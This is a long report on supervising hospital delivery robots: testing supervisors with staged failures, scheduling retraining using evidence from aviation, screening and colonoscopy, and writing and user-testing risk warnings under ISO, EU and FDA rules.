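Finishing the one-day course doesn't show that a supervisor can do the job, so the hospital has to watch the supervisor work at the usual screens and pace, with unannounced failures, and compare the results with the written standard. The simulator should record when the supervisor presses stop, because an examiner can't judge a 1.5-second limit by eye. For a fire or a lost connection, two examiners can mark the same checklist separately. If they often disagree, the checklist is too vague. The course instructor shouldn't be one of the examiners, because every failed trainee reflects badly on their teaching.

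Employers often rely on attendance records and multiple-choice tests instead, which are cheap and easy to show an inspector. An attendance record shows that someone was present, not that they learned to catch errors. Planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan after their 20-hour AI course. A multiple-choice test can confirm that a supervisor knows the escape routes, so it is a sensible check before hours in the simulator. But a question that begins "A robot isn't slowing down for a patient" already describes the problem, so it doesn't test whether the supervisor would notice it, which is the hardest part of the task.

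### How many failures a supervisor must catch

The draft objective required supervisors to stop the robot in time in at least 18 of 20 staged failures, or 90%. Luck plays a large part in only 20 trials. A supervisor who would stop the robot in time in 80% of such failures over the long run would still pass the test about one time in five.

A better method starts with a detection rate the hospital considers too low, such as 90%. A supervisor who catches 90% of failures in the long run has about a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 in a row, and a worse supervisor has a smaller chance. In that sense, a score of 29 out of 29 gives 95% confidence that the supervisor's true rate exceeds 90%. A score of 28 out of 28 falls just short, because a supervisor with a 90% rate would get it 5.2% of the time.

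Allowing one miss raises the required number of failures to 46. The chance of at most one miss in *n* failures is 0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 0.05 when *n* is 46.

| Misses allowed | Staged failures needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

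The last two columns show that a test allowing no misses would reject more than three-quarters of supervisors who catch 95% of failures.

Examiners have to choose the number of staged failures in advance. If a trainee misses one of 29 and the examiner then adds 17 more, for a total of 46, the risk of wrongly passing a supervisor who catches 90% of failures rises from under 5% to about 7%. The failures also have to vary, as they do in the course.

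For the hospital, proving a 90% catch rate is probably not worth the time, because supervisors can catch so few of the real failures. A pass mark of 28 out of 30 failures gives 95% confidence that a supervisor's true catch rate exceeds 80%, and a supervisor who catches 95% of failures has an 81% chance of passing. The test also needs about 60 robots that slow normally, of which the supervisor may wrongly stop no more than two. At the pace of the course's drill, the test takes two and a half hours, which the hospital should spread over several sessions.

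Allowing retakes makes any pass mark easier to reach by chance. A supervisor with a true rate of 80% has about a 4% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 12% chance of passing within three. The hospital should require more practice between attempts, use new failures each time, and limit the number of attempts.

### Announced tests overstate performance

In this test, one robot in three fails to slow down. At work, a robot misses a person once in 12,000 trips, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

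Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the difference among experts. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases had been added. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in everyday work.

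Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rare cancer is in everyday work, but acknowledge that the settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. The cause hardly matters to an examiner, because experts did better when they knew it was a test. The gap won't be the same size for people supervising robots, because a person the robot has missed is far rarer than a cancer in screening, but probably easier to see than an early tumor.

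### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work using threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report the threat as if it were real, and then learns whether they caught it. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of these threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

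The images aren't always convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners at a European airport rate how realistic 600 of them looked. After correction for the mix of images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would put them. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

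Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the inserted threats. They would probably catch fewer real ones, because an oddly placed gun is easier to spot than a hidden one. Screeners could also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that those with higher hit rates also do better in certification tests.

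Real weapons are so rare that it is harder to establish whether the insertions help screeners find them. The best evidence comes from experiments reviewed in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). In one, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, of which 2% contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. People were then no more likely to miss a target outside the bursts than during them, but they also raised more false alarms. In two later experiments, one with baggage screeners, bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless items. But the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

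Chen and Howe instead compared a constant supply of inserted targets with having two people check every image. Volunteers looked for letters in one experiment and tumor-like disks in the other. With inserted targets, they found more of the disks that counted toward the result but also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from distractors was about the same. In the letter experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double checking. Double checking is a tougher baseline than airports need, because their alternative is usually one screener with no inserted images.

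Inserted images probably work mostly by making people more willing to report something. That suits an airport, where opening a bag takes only a minute. In the hospital, each false alarm stops a robot, so the hospital would have to count needless stops as well as the problems supervisors catch.

The robots' developer could build a similar system that superimposes an image of a person on the live view of a moving robot after the supervisor has opened that view. The live picture should stay visible and the stop button should work as usual, in case a real person is there too. The developer could insert a wrong suggested answer more easily, because a robot asking for help has already stopped and the software can hold it there until the supervisor has seen the correction. The hospital should tell supervisors that it inserts tests, but not when.

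Inserting figures into robots' views at random, including views nobody has open, would test the safety plan rather than the supervisor. The result would be useful, but blaming the supervisor for the misses would be unfair.

### Which flying skills fade

Passing a test shows only what a supervisor can do at the time of the test. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how well pilots keep their manual skills after years of using automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation removed. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with the autopilot and its on-screen guidance both off, and none practiced navigating without the flight computer.

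| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Hold the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| | Hold the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| | Hold the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigating without the computer | Identify where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| | Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
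| Finding faults without alerts | Cross-check a faulty altimeter | 5 of 16 pilots didn't |
| | Cross-check a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 pilots didn't |

Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without a significant error. When the researchers made every airspeed reading inaccurate, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning. Half of them triggered it at least four times.

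The study tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores, so it can't show that any skill had declined. Finding faults may always have been the hardest part. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite gives more direct evidence that skills fade. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight had deteriorated significantly.

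About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. They may have lost the skill because they had stopped following what the computer did, although the correlation can't establish that. The seven pilots who said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures.

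Once the robot supervisors have learned to press stop and steer a robot, they should retain those skills fairly well. Their ability to decide which robots to move in a fire, and in what order, will probably fade first.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

A newer and more disputed case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in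 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

The doctors may have lost skill, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for the doctors' workload. Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be regression to the mean.

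Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. This raises another doubt, because busier doctors or different patients would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Loss of skill could also have lowered both rates, but only if the AI made up for just part of the loss.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the work when a tool reliably handles one part. If either explanation is right, doctors need to refocus more than they need to relearn anything. In a reply, three of the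 study's researchers called it "hypothesis-generating".

Later studies haven't reproduced the fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared rooms with and without AI at one Japanese center over three years. Unaided detection did not decline across 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors may have improved with time, which could hide some loss of skill. The Japanese team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that studies of deskilling differed too much for definite conclusions.

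Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't exactly replicate the Polish one, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. As Pedersen and colleagues note, a temporary effect might have worn off. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps.

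The evidence is too limited to conclude that AI will erode hospital staff's skills within months. But it is a good reason to measure people's unaided performance before introducing a system, since nobody can detect a decline without a baseline. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it.

### When to train again

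The simplest way to schedule recurrent training is at fixed intervals. Everyone can see who is overdue, and the deployer doesn't need any data. Waymo recertifies its remote assistants every six months. But some people will train before they need to and others too late. Setting different intervals for different skills reduces this problem. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

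Retraining people when their measured performance is low, as airports do with hit rates, directs training time to those who need it. But small samples give unreliable scores. A supervisor who catches 90% of failures in the long run will miss two or more in a test of ten about a quarter of the time, so a hospital that retrained everyone with such a score would retrain many people who were only unlucky. The method also covers only the skills the deployer measures. A supervisor who scores perfectly at spotting people the system missed may have forgotten what to do in a fire.

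Evidence-based training for airline pilots focuses on what gives crews trouble in each generation of aircraft. Analysts identify these problems from accident and incident data, records of routine flights and earlier training results. The International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual on the method in 2013, and European rules let airlines use it in place of older recurrent checks. In the simulator, an instructor assesses pilots in a realistic scenario, then concentrates on their weaknesses. Topics return at different intervals over three years, with the most important in every session.

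This keeps training focused on what actually goes wrong, but it needs a lot of data. Airlines can pool records from millions of flights. The hospital's own records would mostly cover requests for help, which supervisors already handle well. The developer could pool reports from every hospital that uses its robots, and the hospital should ask for this in the contract.

### A schedule for the five supervisors

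The hospital can combine all three methods. The intervals in this schedule are based on judgment, and the hospital should change them if its own results support different ones.

| When | What each supervisor does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift | Handles two superimposed people and two wrong suggestions, with immediate feedback | Real silent failures are too rare to provide practice |
| Every month | Answers requests for an hour without suggested answers | Judging a camera view unaided may fade |
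| Every three months | Spends an hour in the simulator on a fire, a lost connection and driving a robot remotely | Procedures can fade within four months |
| Every year | Repeats the full test with new failures | The score is comparable with the first one |
| After eight weeks away | Completes the three-month session before working alone | The job has provided no practice |
| After a serious incident at any hospital using the robots | Practices a version of it, at once if it could recur soon | Known failures should reach training quickly |

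Each supervisor works about one shift every five days, so the hospital would collect 30 responses to superimposed people from each supervisor in 75 days. Four or more misses could trigger a refresher and a new test. That rule would catch 88% of supervisors whose true detection rate had dropped to 80%, and would wrongly flag about 6% of those still at 95%. People do worse at work than in announced tests, so the hospital may find after a few months that the threshold is too strict.

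The simulator sessions and the yearly test take each supervisor six and a half hours a year, less than 1% of the 730 hours they spend on duty. If the developer can't provide superimposed figures, the hospital could run a half-hour simulated shift every month instead, although supervisors would know they were being tested. A software change may require extra training between the scheduled sessions.

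With only five supervisors, taking one off duty leaves four to cover the shifts, so managers will be tempted to overlook a failed test. The hospital should decide in advance who will cover, and let someone who doesn't manage the rota decide whether to take a supervisor off duty.

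## Writing the risk information for end users

The hospital can train its five supervisors and test them every year, but the nurses, patients and visitors who meet the robots in the corridors learn about the risks only from notices, labels and screen messages. Whoever writes these should start from the developer's hazard record, which lists each danger, the measures taken against it and the risk that remains.

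### From the hazard record to the text

Engineers write hazard records for other engineers, so a nurse would learn little from reading one. A writer can turn the record into usable text in five steps:

1. Collect the residual risks, including those the developer judged acceptable.
2. For each risk, write down who meets it, where, and what they are doing at the time.
3. State the hazard, its consequence and the action that avoids it.
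4. Choose where the text appears: on a label, on a screen, in a quick guide or in the full manual.
5. Note which entry each sentence came from, so that a change to the entry triggers a rewrite.

For the robots, the result might look like this.

| Residual risk | Who meets it, and when | What they need to know | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot neither detects a person nor stops | Anyone in a corridor, with a few seconds' notice | It could hit you, so move out of its way | Label on the robot, corridor signs, staff notice |
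| A robot takes longer to stop on a wet floor | A nurse choosing a destination | It could slide into someone, so don't send it past a wet area | The screen where the nurse sends the robot |
| A robot stops in a fire doorway | Staff during an evacuation | It could block the way out, so call the supervisor to move it | Fire plan |
| The battery short-circuits during replacement | A technician with the cover off | It could burn you, so disconnect it first | Service manual, label under the cover |

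Where a warning should appear depends largely on when the user needs it. A nurse who read about wet floors in a manual last month may not remember them when sending a robot, but is unlikely to miss a question about them on the screen used to send it.

The action is the hardest part of a warning to write. "Take care around robots" is too vague to act on. If the writer can't name an action the user could take in the time available, the warning won't protect the user, and the entry should go back to the engineers.

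A spreadsheet is enough for the last step. If the developer raises the robots' speed from 1 to 1.5 meters a second, someone five meters away has 3.3 seconds to move instead of five. The writer then needs to find every sentence that assumes people have time to step aside.

### What the standards and regulators ask for

Three international standards cover different parts of this work. IEC/IEEE 82079-1 applies to instructions for almost any product. It deals mainly with the quality of the text and the process of writing it, and asks for both completeness and minimalism, two aims that conflict. ISO 20417, for medical devices, is closer to a checklist of what must appear on the device, on its packaging and in its instructions, including residual risks. ISO 12100, for machinery, places information after design and protective devices in the order of risk reduction, and bases the information's location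 on the risk, the machine's design and when the user needs it. It also rules out signs that carry only the word "Danger".

The robots' developer would use ISO 12100 to decide what to warn about and IEC/IEEE 82079-1 to decide how to write the warnings. ISO 20417 would apply only if the robots counted as medical devices, which is unlikely for machines that carry linen.

The European Commission's *Article 13* adds requirements specific to AI. Instructions for a high-risk system must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and paragraph 3 lists their minimum contents. The robots fall under machinery law, but that law's future AI requirements must reflect Article 13. The last column therefore gives invented examples of what the robots' developer might write.

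| Item | Required content | Possible entry for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Contact details of the provider and any authorized representative | A name, an address and a 24-hour phone number |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Carrying supplies between departments, never people |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | One silent failure in 12,000 trips, on dry floors |
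| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Linen stacked high enough to block the camera |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, features that help explain the output | The screen outlines each person the robot has detected |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific people or groups | Separate detection rates for children and wheelchair users |
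| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, input specifications and relevant facts about the training and test data | No training images from children's wards |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, help with interpreting the output | "Path clear" means the camera found no obstacle, and it can miss one |
| (c) | Any changes planned at the initial assessment | A retrained person detector every six months |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | A trained supervisor, who can't watch every robot |
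| (e) | Computing resources, lifetime, maintenance and updates | Clean the camera every day |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | How to save the record of a near miss |

Developers will find the list much easier to complete if they collect this material while building the system. To help them do this, the AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches engineering practices to individual items on the list.

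The phrase "when appropriate" weakens item (b)(v). A developer whose robots are bad at detecting wheelchairs has an obvious reason to decide that separate figures aren't appropriate, although wheelchair users would want them most.

In the United States, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025 and has not yet finalized it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalizing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, but the underlying rule that labeling must contain adequate directions for use is binding.

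The draft covers much of what Article 13 does but is more specific about performance. The FDA wants every performance estimate to come with a confidence interval, and generally expects separate results by patient characteristics, site and equipment. It also asks developers to state that the device uses AI, how much the device automates and what happens if it loses an input, and to list all known limitations, including some too minor for a formal warning.

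The two documents also differ on who gets the information. Article 13 addresses deployers. In its draft, the FDA wants a suitable reading level for each group of users, and separate material for patients and caregivers who are meant to use the device. Patients and caregivers count as users if they operate the device, interpret its results or make decisions based on them. A patient standing in a robot's path does none of these things, so the draft leaves that patient out, as Article 13 does.

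The draft also treats missing or unclear information as a risk in itself. For the robots, the hazard record would then list "supervisor takes 'path clear' to mean that nothing is there" alongside the mechanical dangers.

### What an autonomous system adds

Users of an autonomous machine need to know both its operating limits and what it does outside them. "Use on dry floors only" may be enough for an ordinary machine, but a nurse can't tell from that instruction whether the hospital's robot will detect water and stop, which is a nuisance, or carry on, which is dangerous.

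A system's accuracy can vary greatly between groups of people. Suppose that wheelchair users make up 5% of the people the robots encounter but half of those they fail to detect. A wheelchair user would then be 19 times as likely as anyone else to go undetected in a given encounter. The overall figure of one failure in 12,000 trips would still be correct, but it would mislead wheelchair users by greatly understating their risk.

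Writers need to describe known failures from the end user's point of view, just as they do from the supervisor's. They must also explain what end users are expected to do and what nobody else will do for them. For example, staff who know that the robots have a supervisor may reasonably assume that the supervisor is watching the robot coming toward them.

Finally, an update can change any of this without changing how the machine looks. In the United States, developers of AI-enabled medical devices can get some changes approved in advance under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). This guidance is final, unlike the draft on AI-enabled devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a developer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. The guidance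 also covers labeling duties and the changes that still need a new submission. Item (c) of Article 13 similarly requires developers to disclose planned changes. The useful information for end users is whether an update could alter the operating limits or what they have to do. If the robots have always given way at ward doors and an update might change that, "the software may change" is too vague a warning.

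### Signal words and the cost of extra warnings

ANSI Z535, the American series of standards for safety signs and labels, gives each signal word a fixed meaning.

| Signal word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DANGER | If people don't avoid the hazard, it will cause death or serious injury |
| WARNING | It could cause death or serious injury |
| CAUTION | It could cause minor or moderate injury |
| NOTICE | The message doesn't concern physical injury |

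The risk that the robot fails to detect someone needs the signal word WARNING. CAUTION is too weak because a collision at walking pace could break a frail patient's hip, and DANGER is too strong because most people would escape serious injury. If writers choose the stronger word for every hazard to be safe, as they are often tempted to, readers can no longer tell from the word whether a hazard is as serious as a live cable or as minor as a pinched finger.

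Extra warnings also make the important ones harder to find. Each one looks harmless, and a developer's lawyers may worry more about leaving out a warning than about including too many. In 2011, Jon Duke and colleagues counted an average of about 70 side effects per US drug label, and more than 500 on the longest. A doctor has to search through them for the two or three that matter to a particular patient.

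If the ward notice listed 12 hazards in the same type size and busy nurses each read three at random, only one nurse in four would read about collisions. The writer can shorten the list by cutting warnings against things a sensible reader wouldn't do anyway. Nurses don't need a warning against opening the battery compartment, but visitors to a children's ward may well need one against letting a child ride on a robot.

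### Putting the risk into numbers

According to the earlier estimate, about 0.18 collisions a year would still occur with the stopping device fitted. A writer can state this risk accurately in several ways.

| Wording | Likely impression |
|---|---|
| One collision in 2.4 million trips | It will never happen |
| One in about 110 years on each ward, if 20 wards share the risk equally | It will never happen here |
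| One in five or six years in this hospital | It is rare, but it could happen |
| About 18 a year in 100 hospitals like this one | It happens all the time |

The denominator should match the reader's situation. Ward staff work in one hospital, so "in this hospital" suits them. A regulator comparing robots from different developers would need the rate per trip.

Leaving out the denominator causes worse confusion. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that a drug carried a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. Some patients thought they would have problems in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters, but the psychiatrist meant that three to five in every ten patients would have a problem. Replacing the numbers with words doesn't help much. In European drug leaflets, "common" means that a side effect occurs in between one in 100 and one in ten people,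 but readers in experiments typically guess a much higher figure.

A statement that the device "prevents 95% of collisions" leaves out how many remain. It would also be true of a hospital where collisions fell from 100 a year to five. The wording "from between three and four a year to one in five or six years" gives the reader the collision rates before and after.

Some readers will take "one in five or six years" as a schedule and relax until year five. If collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in any year, including the first, is about one in six. The figure is only an estimate, so "we expect" is more honest than "there will be".

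Staff also need a figure for near misses, which they are ten times as likely to see as collisions. If the device fails in 5% of the 36.5 silent failures a year, a robot will keep moving toward a person somewhere in the hospital about twice a year, and the person will usually step aside.

### Full disclosure or a short list

The best argument for telling people everything is that a writer can't predict which fact someone will need. The FDA gives the example of software whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Most doctors will never need to know this, but it matters a great deal to a doctor when the software has just suggested that diagnosis. There is also a moral argument that patients should be able to find out what risk they bear, since the developer and the hospital accepted it on their behalf.

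The University of York's *2.1 System-level verification*, written by a team at the Australian National University, makes a case for telling consumers very little. It proposes a single safety indicator for robots, similar to the star ratings for new cars. Software would search for human movements that make a robot crash, then measure how far they differ from safe ones. If only very unusual movements caused a crash, the robot would score well. Consumers would need to know what the score means, but not how the software calculates it. They would have the robot retested after every major update, and the team thinks each test could take 15 to 30 minutes.

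The team acknowledges that the method is at an early stage. Even with a perfect score to help the hospital choose between two robots, a nurse would still need a warning that explains what to do when one approaches.

The hospital can resolve much of the disagreement by publishing two versions. The short one should list the risks that could seriously hurt the reader and that the reader can act on at that moment. The hospital should put everything else in the full manual and explain in the short version where to find it. Patients should be able to see the manual too, even if hardly any ask.

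### Tesla's "Autopilot" in California

Warnings in a manual do little if the product's name contradicts them. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the marketing described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The driver still had to supervise the car throughout.

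At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to its numerous disclosures that drivers must actively supervise the features, Claims Journal reported. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The DMV had already acknowledged the disclaimers in its complaint but argued that they contradicted the advertising and did not cure the violation, The Drive reported.

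Administrative law judge Juliet Cox sided with the DMV in November 2025. Oberoi reports in *California Judge Rules That Tesla Engaged in Deceptive Marketing for FSD* that Cox wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with this name could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention". Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days.

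The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that Tesla had complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing and would keep both licenses. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a name that at least includes the driver's job.

Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. In its complaint, dated February 13, it argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused and had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, which is openly hostile to the suit, reports that roughly a third of buyers in Tesla's own poll were at least partly confused by the names. If that is right, Tesla's argument about confusion is weak. But the case was about what the advertising would lead people to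 believe, and the decision doesn't establish that the names caused any particular crash.

The same thing could easily happen with the robots. If the developer promises in its brochure that they "always stop for people", and the hospital repeats this on its website, staff will have heard the promise before they see the warning. EU machinery law prohibits sales literature that contradicts the safety instructions. Whoever maintains the hazard record should therefore approve product names, brochures and press releases as well as the manual.

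### Two notices for the hospital

The notice for ward staff might read:

> **WARNING: A robot may not stop for you or your patient.** Robots sometimes fail to detect people, and a collision could seriously injure a frail patient. Move out of a robot's way, and move patients who can't move themselves. Don't wait to see whether it stops. Don't rely on the supervisor to stop it, because one supervisor looks after 20 robots and can't watch them all. If a robot stops very late or not at all, call the robot desk on 5555, even if nobody is hurt. We expect a robot to keep moving toward someone about twice a year in this hospital, and to hit someone about once every five or six years. The full manual is at the nurses' station. This notice is for software version 3.2 (hazard record, entry 17).

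The heading contains the hazard because some people will read only the heading. It describes what staff would see, a robot that doesn't stop, instead of its software fault. The instruction not to wait is there because a nurse who waited to be sure something was wrong would have less than three seconds left.

The requested reports would also help the hospital check both the failure rate and the 95% figure for the stopping device. The device should turn most silent failures into abrupt late stops, about one every 10 days, which someone may notice. Some of the reported stops would turn out to be normal braking.

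The notice leaves out the 95% figure because both of its numbers already allow for the device, and telling staff that a second sensor usually stops the robot might encourage them to stand still. The estimate of 0.18 collisions a year assumes that nine people in ten get out of the way. If only eight in ten did, collisions would double to about 0.36 a year. The notice also leaves out wet floors and fire doors because staff will find those instructions on the sending screen and in the fire plan.

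Patients get a shorter version:

> **WARNING: Robots use this corridor. They may not see you and could hit you.** Stand aside and let them pass. If you can't move aside quickly, ask a member of staff to go with you.

The signal word stays the same, because a robot is at least as dangerous to a patient as to a nurse. "See" replaces "detect" because it is plainer. Patients need to read the advice to ask for help before they set out, so the sign belongs at the ward exit, low enough to read from a wheelchair. The robot itself should carry an even shorter warning, such as "May not stop. Keep clear" beside a picture of a collision, for people who have only seconds to read it.

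This sign has no figures. In a hospital with 500 patients, someone staying three days would have a less than one-in-300,000 chance of being hit, even if every collision involved a patient. The chance is higher for people who can't move quickly, but the advice would be the same. Patients who want the figures can ask for the manual.

Some patients can't read the sign, and others will be too confused or sedated to act on it. For these patients the hospital has to rely on the staff notice, so its first instruction includes moving patients who can't move themselves.

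## Testing the risk information with users

The people who wrote the robot notices find them clear, but that is weak evidence that the notices work. A nurse could overlook the staff notice, misread it, doubt it, or agree with it and still stay in the robot's path. Each failure needs a different fix, so a useful test has to show which one happened. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson noted in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (2002) that very few real-world warnings had been tested for effectiveness.

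### What has to go right

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing model, which describes a warning's path from its source, through a channel such as a label, to the person who receives it. That person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated before they act on it. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), describe a 2006 version that divides noticing into switching attention to the warning and keeping it there long enough to read it. That version also accounts for the surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people nearby. Tests in a hospital should record separately whether the person is physically able to act.

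| What has to happen | How the robot warnings could fail | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice it | A nurse walks past a crowded noticeboard | Ask people who have just passed the board what was on it |
| Understand it | A visitor thinks "May not stop" means the robot doesn't call at this ward | Ask people to explain the label and say what they would do |
| Believe it | A porter has seen robots stop hundreds of times | Ask whether the next robot will stop, and why |
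| Feel motivated | A nurse is late and expects the robot to give way | Watch someone on an urgent errand meet a robot |
| Be able to act | A patient with a walking frame can't move aside in time | Time people who use walking frames |

If each of the five stages lost one person in five, only about a third of readers would act on the warning (0.8⁵ = 33%). Perfect wording would fix only one stage, raising that to 41%. The calculation is crude because the stages overlap. For example, Wogalter and colleagues point out that a familiar warning can remind people of a hazard even after they stop consciously reading it.

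A warning's location strongly affects whether people notice it. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. People are less likely to notice a warning once it is familiar, which is a problem for ward staff who pass the same notice every shift. Changing the warning's appearance from time to time can help.

Motivation to follow a warning depends heavily on the effort required. In a 1989 laboratory experiment, Wogalter and colleagues found that far fewer people put on the protective equipment a warning called for when they had to fetch it from another room. Stepping out of a robot's way takes a second, but moving a patient in a bed takes much longer, so the staff notice will probably work less well for staff who are moving patients, who need it most.

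Ideally, testers would watch whether people obey the warning in real life, but this is often too expensive or dangerous, so many ask people what they would do. The answers are useful for comparing drafts, but they may not match what people actually do, since saying you would step aside is much easier than doing it with a full trolley.

### How medical-device developers test instructions

Among the regulators covered here, the FDA gives the most detailed advice on testing. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) starts with critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Developers find them by analyzing each step of use and studying problems with similar devices. They choose tasks by how severe the harm could be, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a use error in advance, and some errors are ones nobody foresees.

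Developers run formative tests while the text is still a draft. They give a mock-up to a few people, who may think aloud as they use it. Suppose an early robot notice read "Robots may fail to detect obstacles", and two of five nurses said they would keep boxes out of the corridor. The writer would learn in an afternoon that these two didn't realize "obstacles" included people. The developer's own employees can take part at this stage, but they may know the product too well or be too polite to criticize the text.

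The summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, uses the final product, labels and instructions. Participants must resemble real users and perform every critical task in realistic conditions. The manual is available if users would normally have it, but nobody tells participants to read it. They don't think aloud, because that would change how they behave.

Participants also get the same training that real users will get, which may be none. The FDA wants a gap between training and test because people forget. An hour is sometimes enough, but other cases need a day or more. A developer who trains participants thoroughly and tests them ten minutes later learns little about how a nurse will perform a week after a short briefing.

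Testers watch for errors and for close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it does harm. They use neutral, open questions to test knowledge that never shows in behavior, such as knowing that a device is dangerous near concentrated oxygen. Afterwards, they interview each participant about what went wrong.

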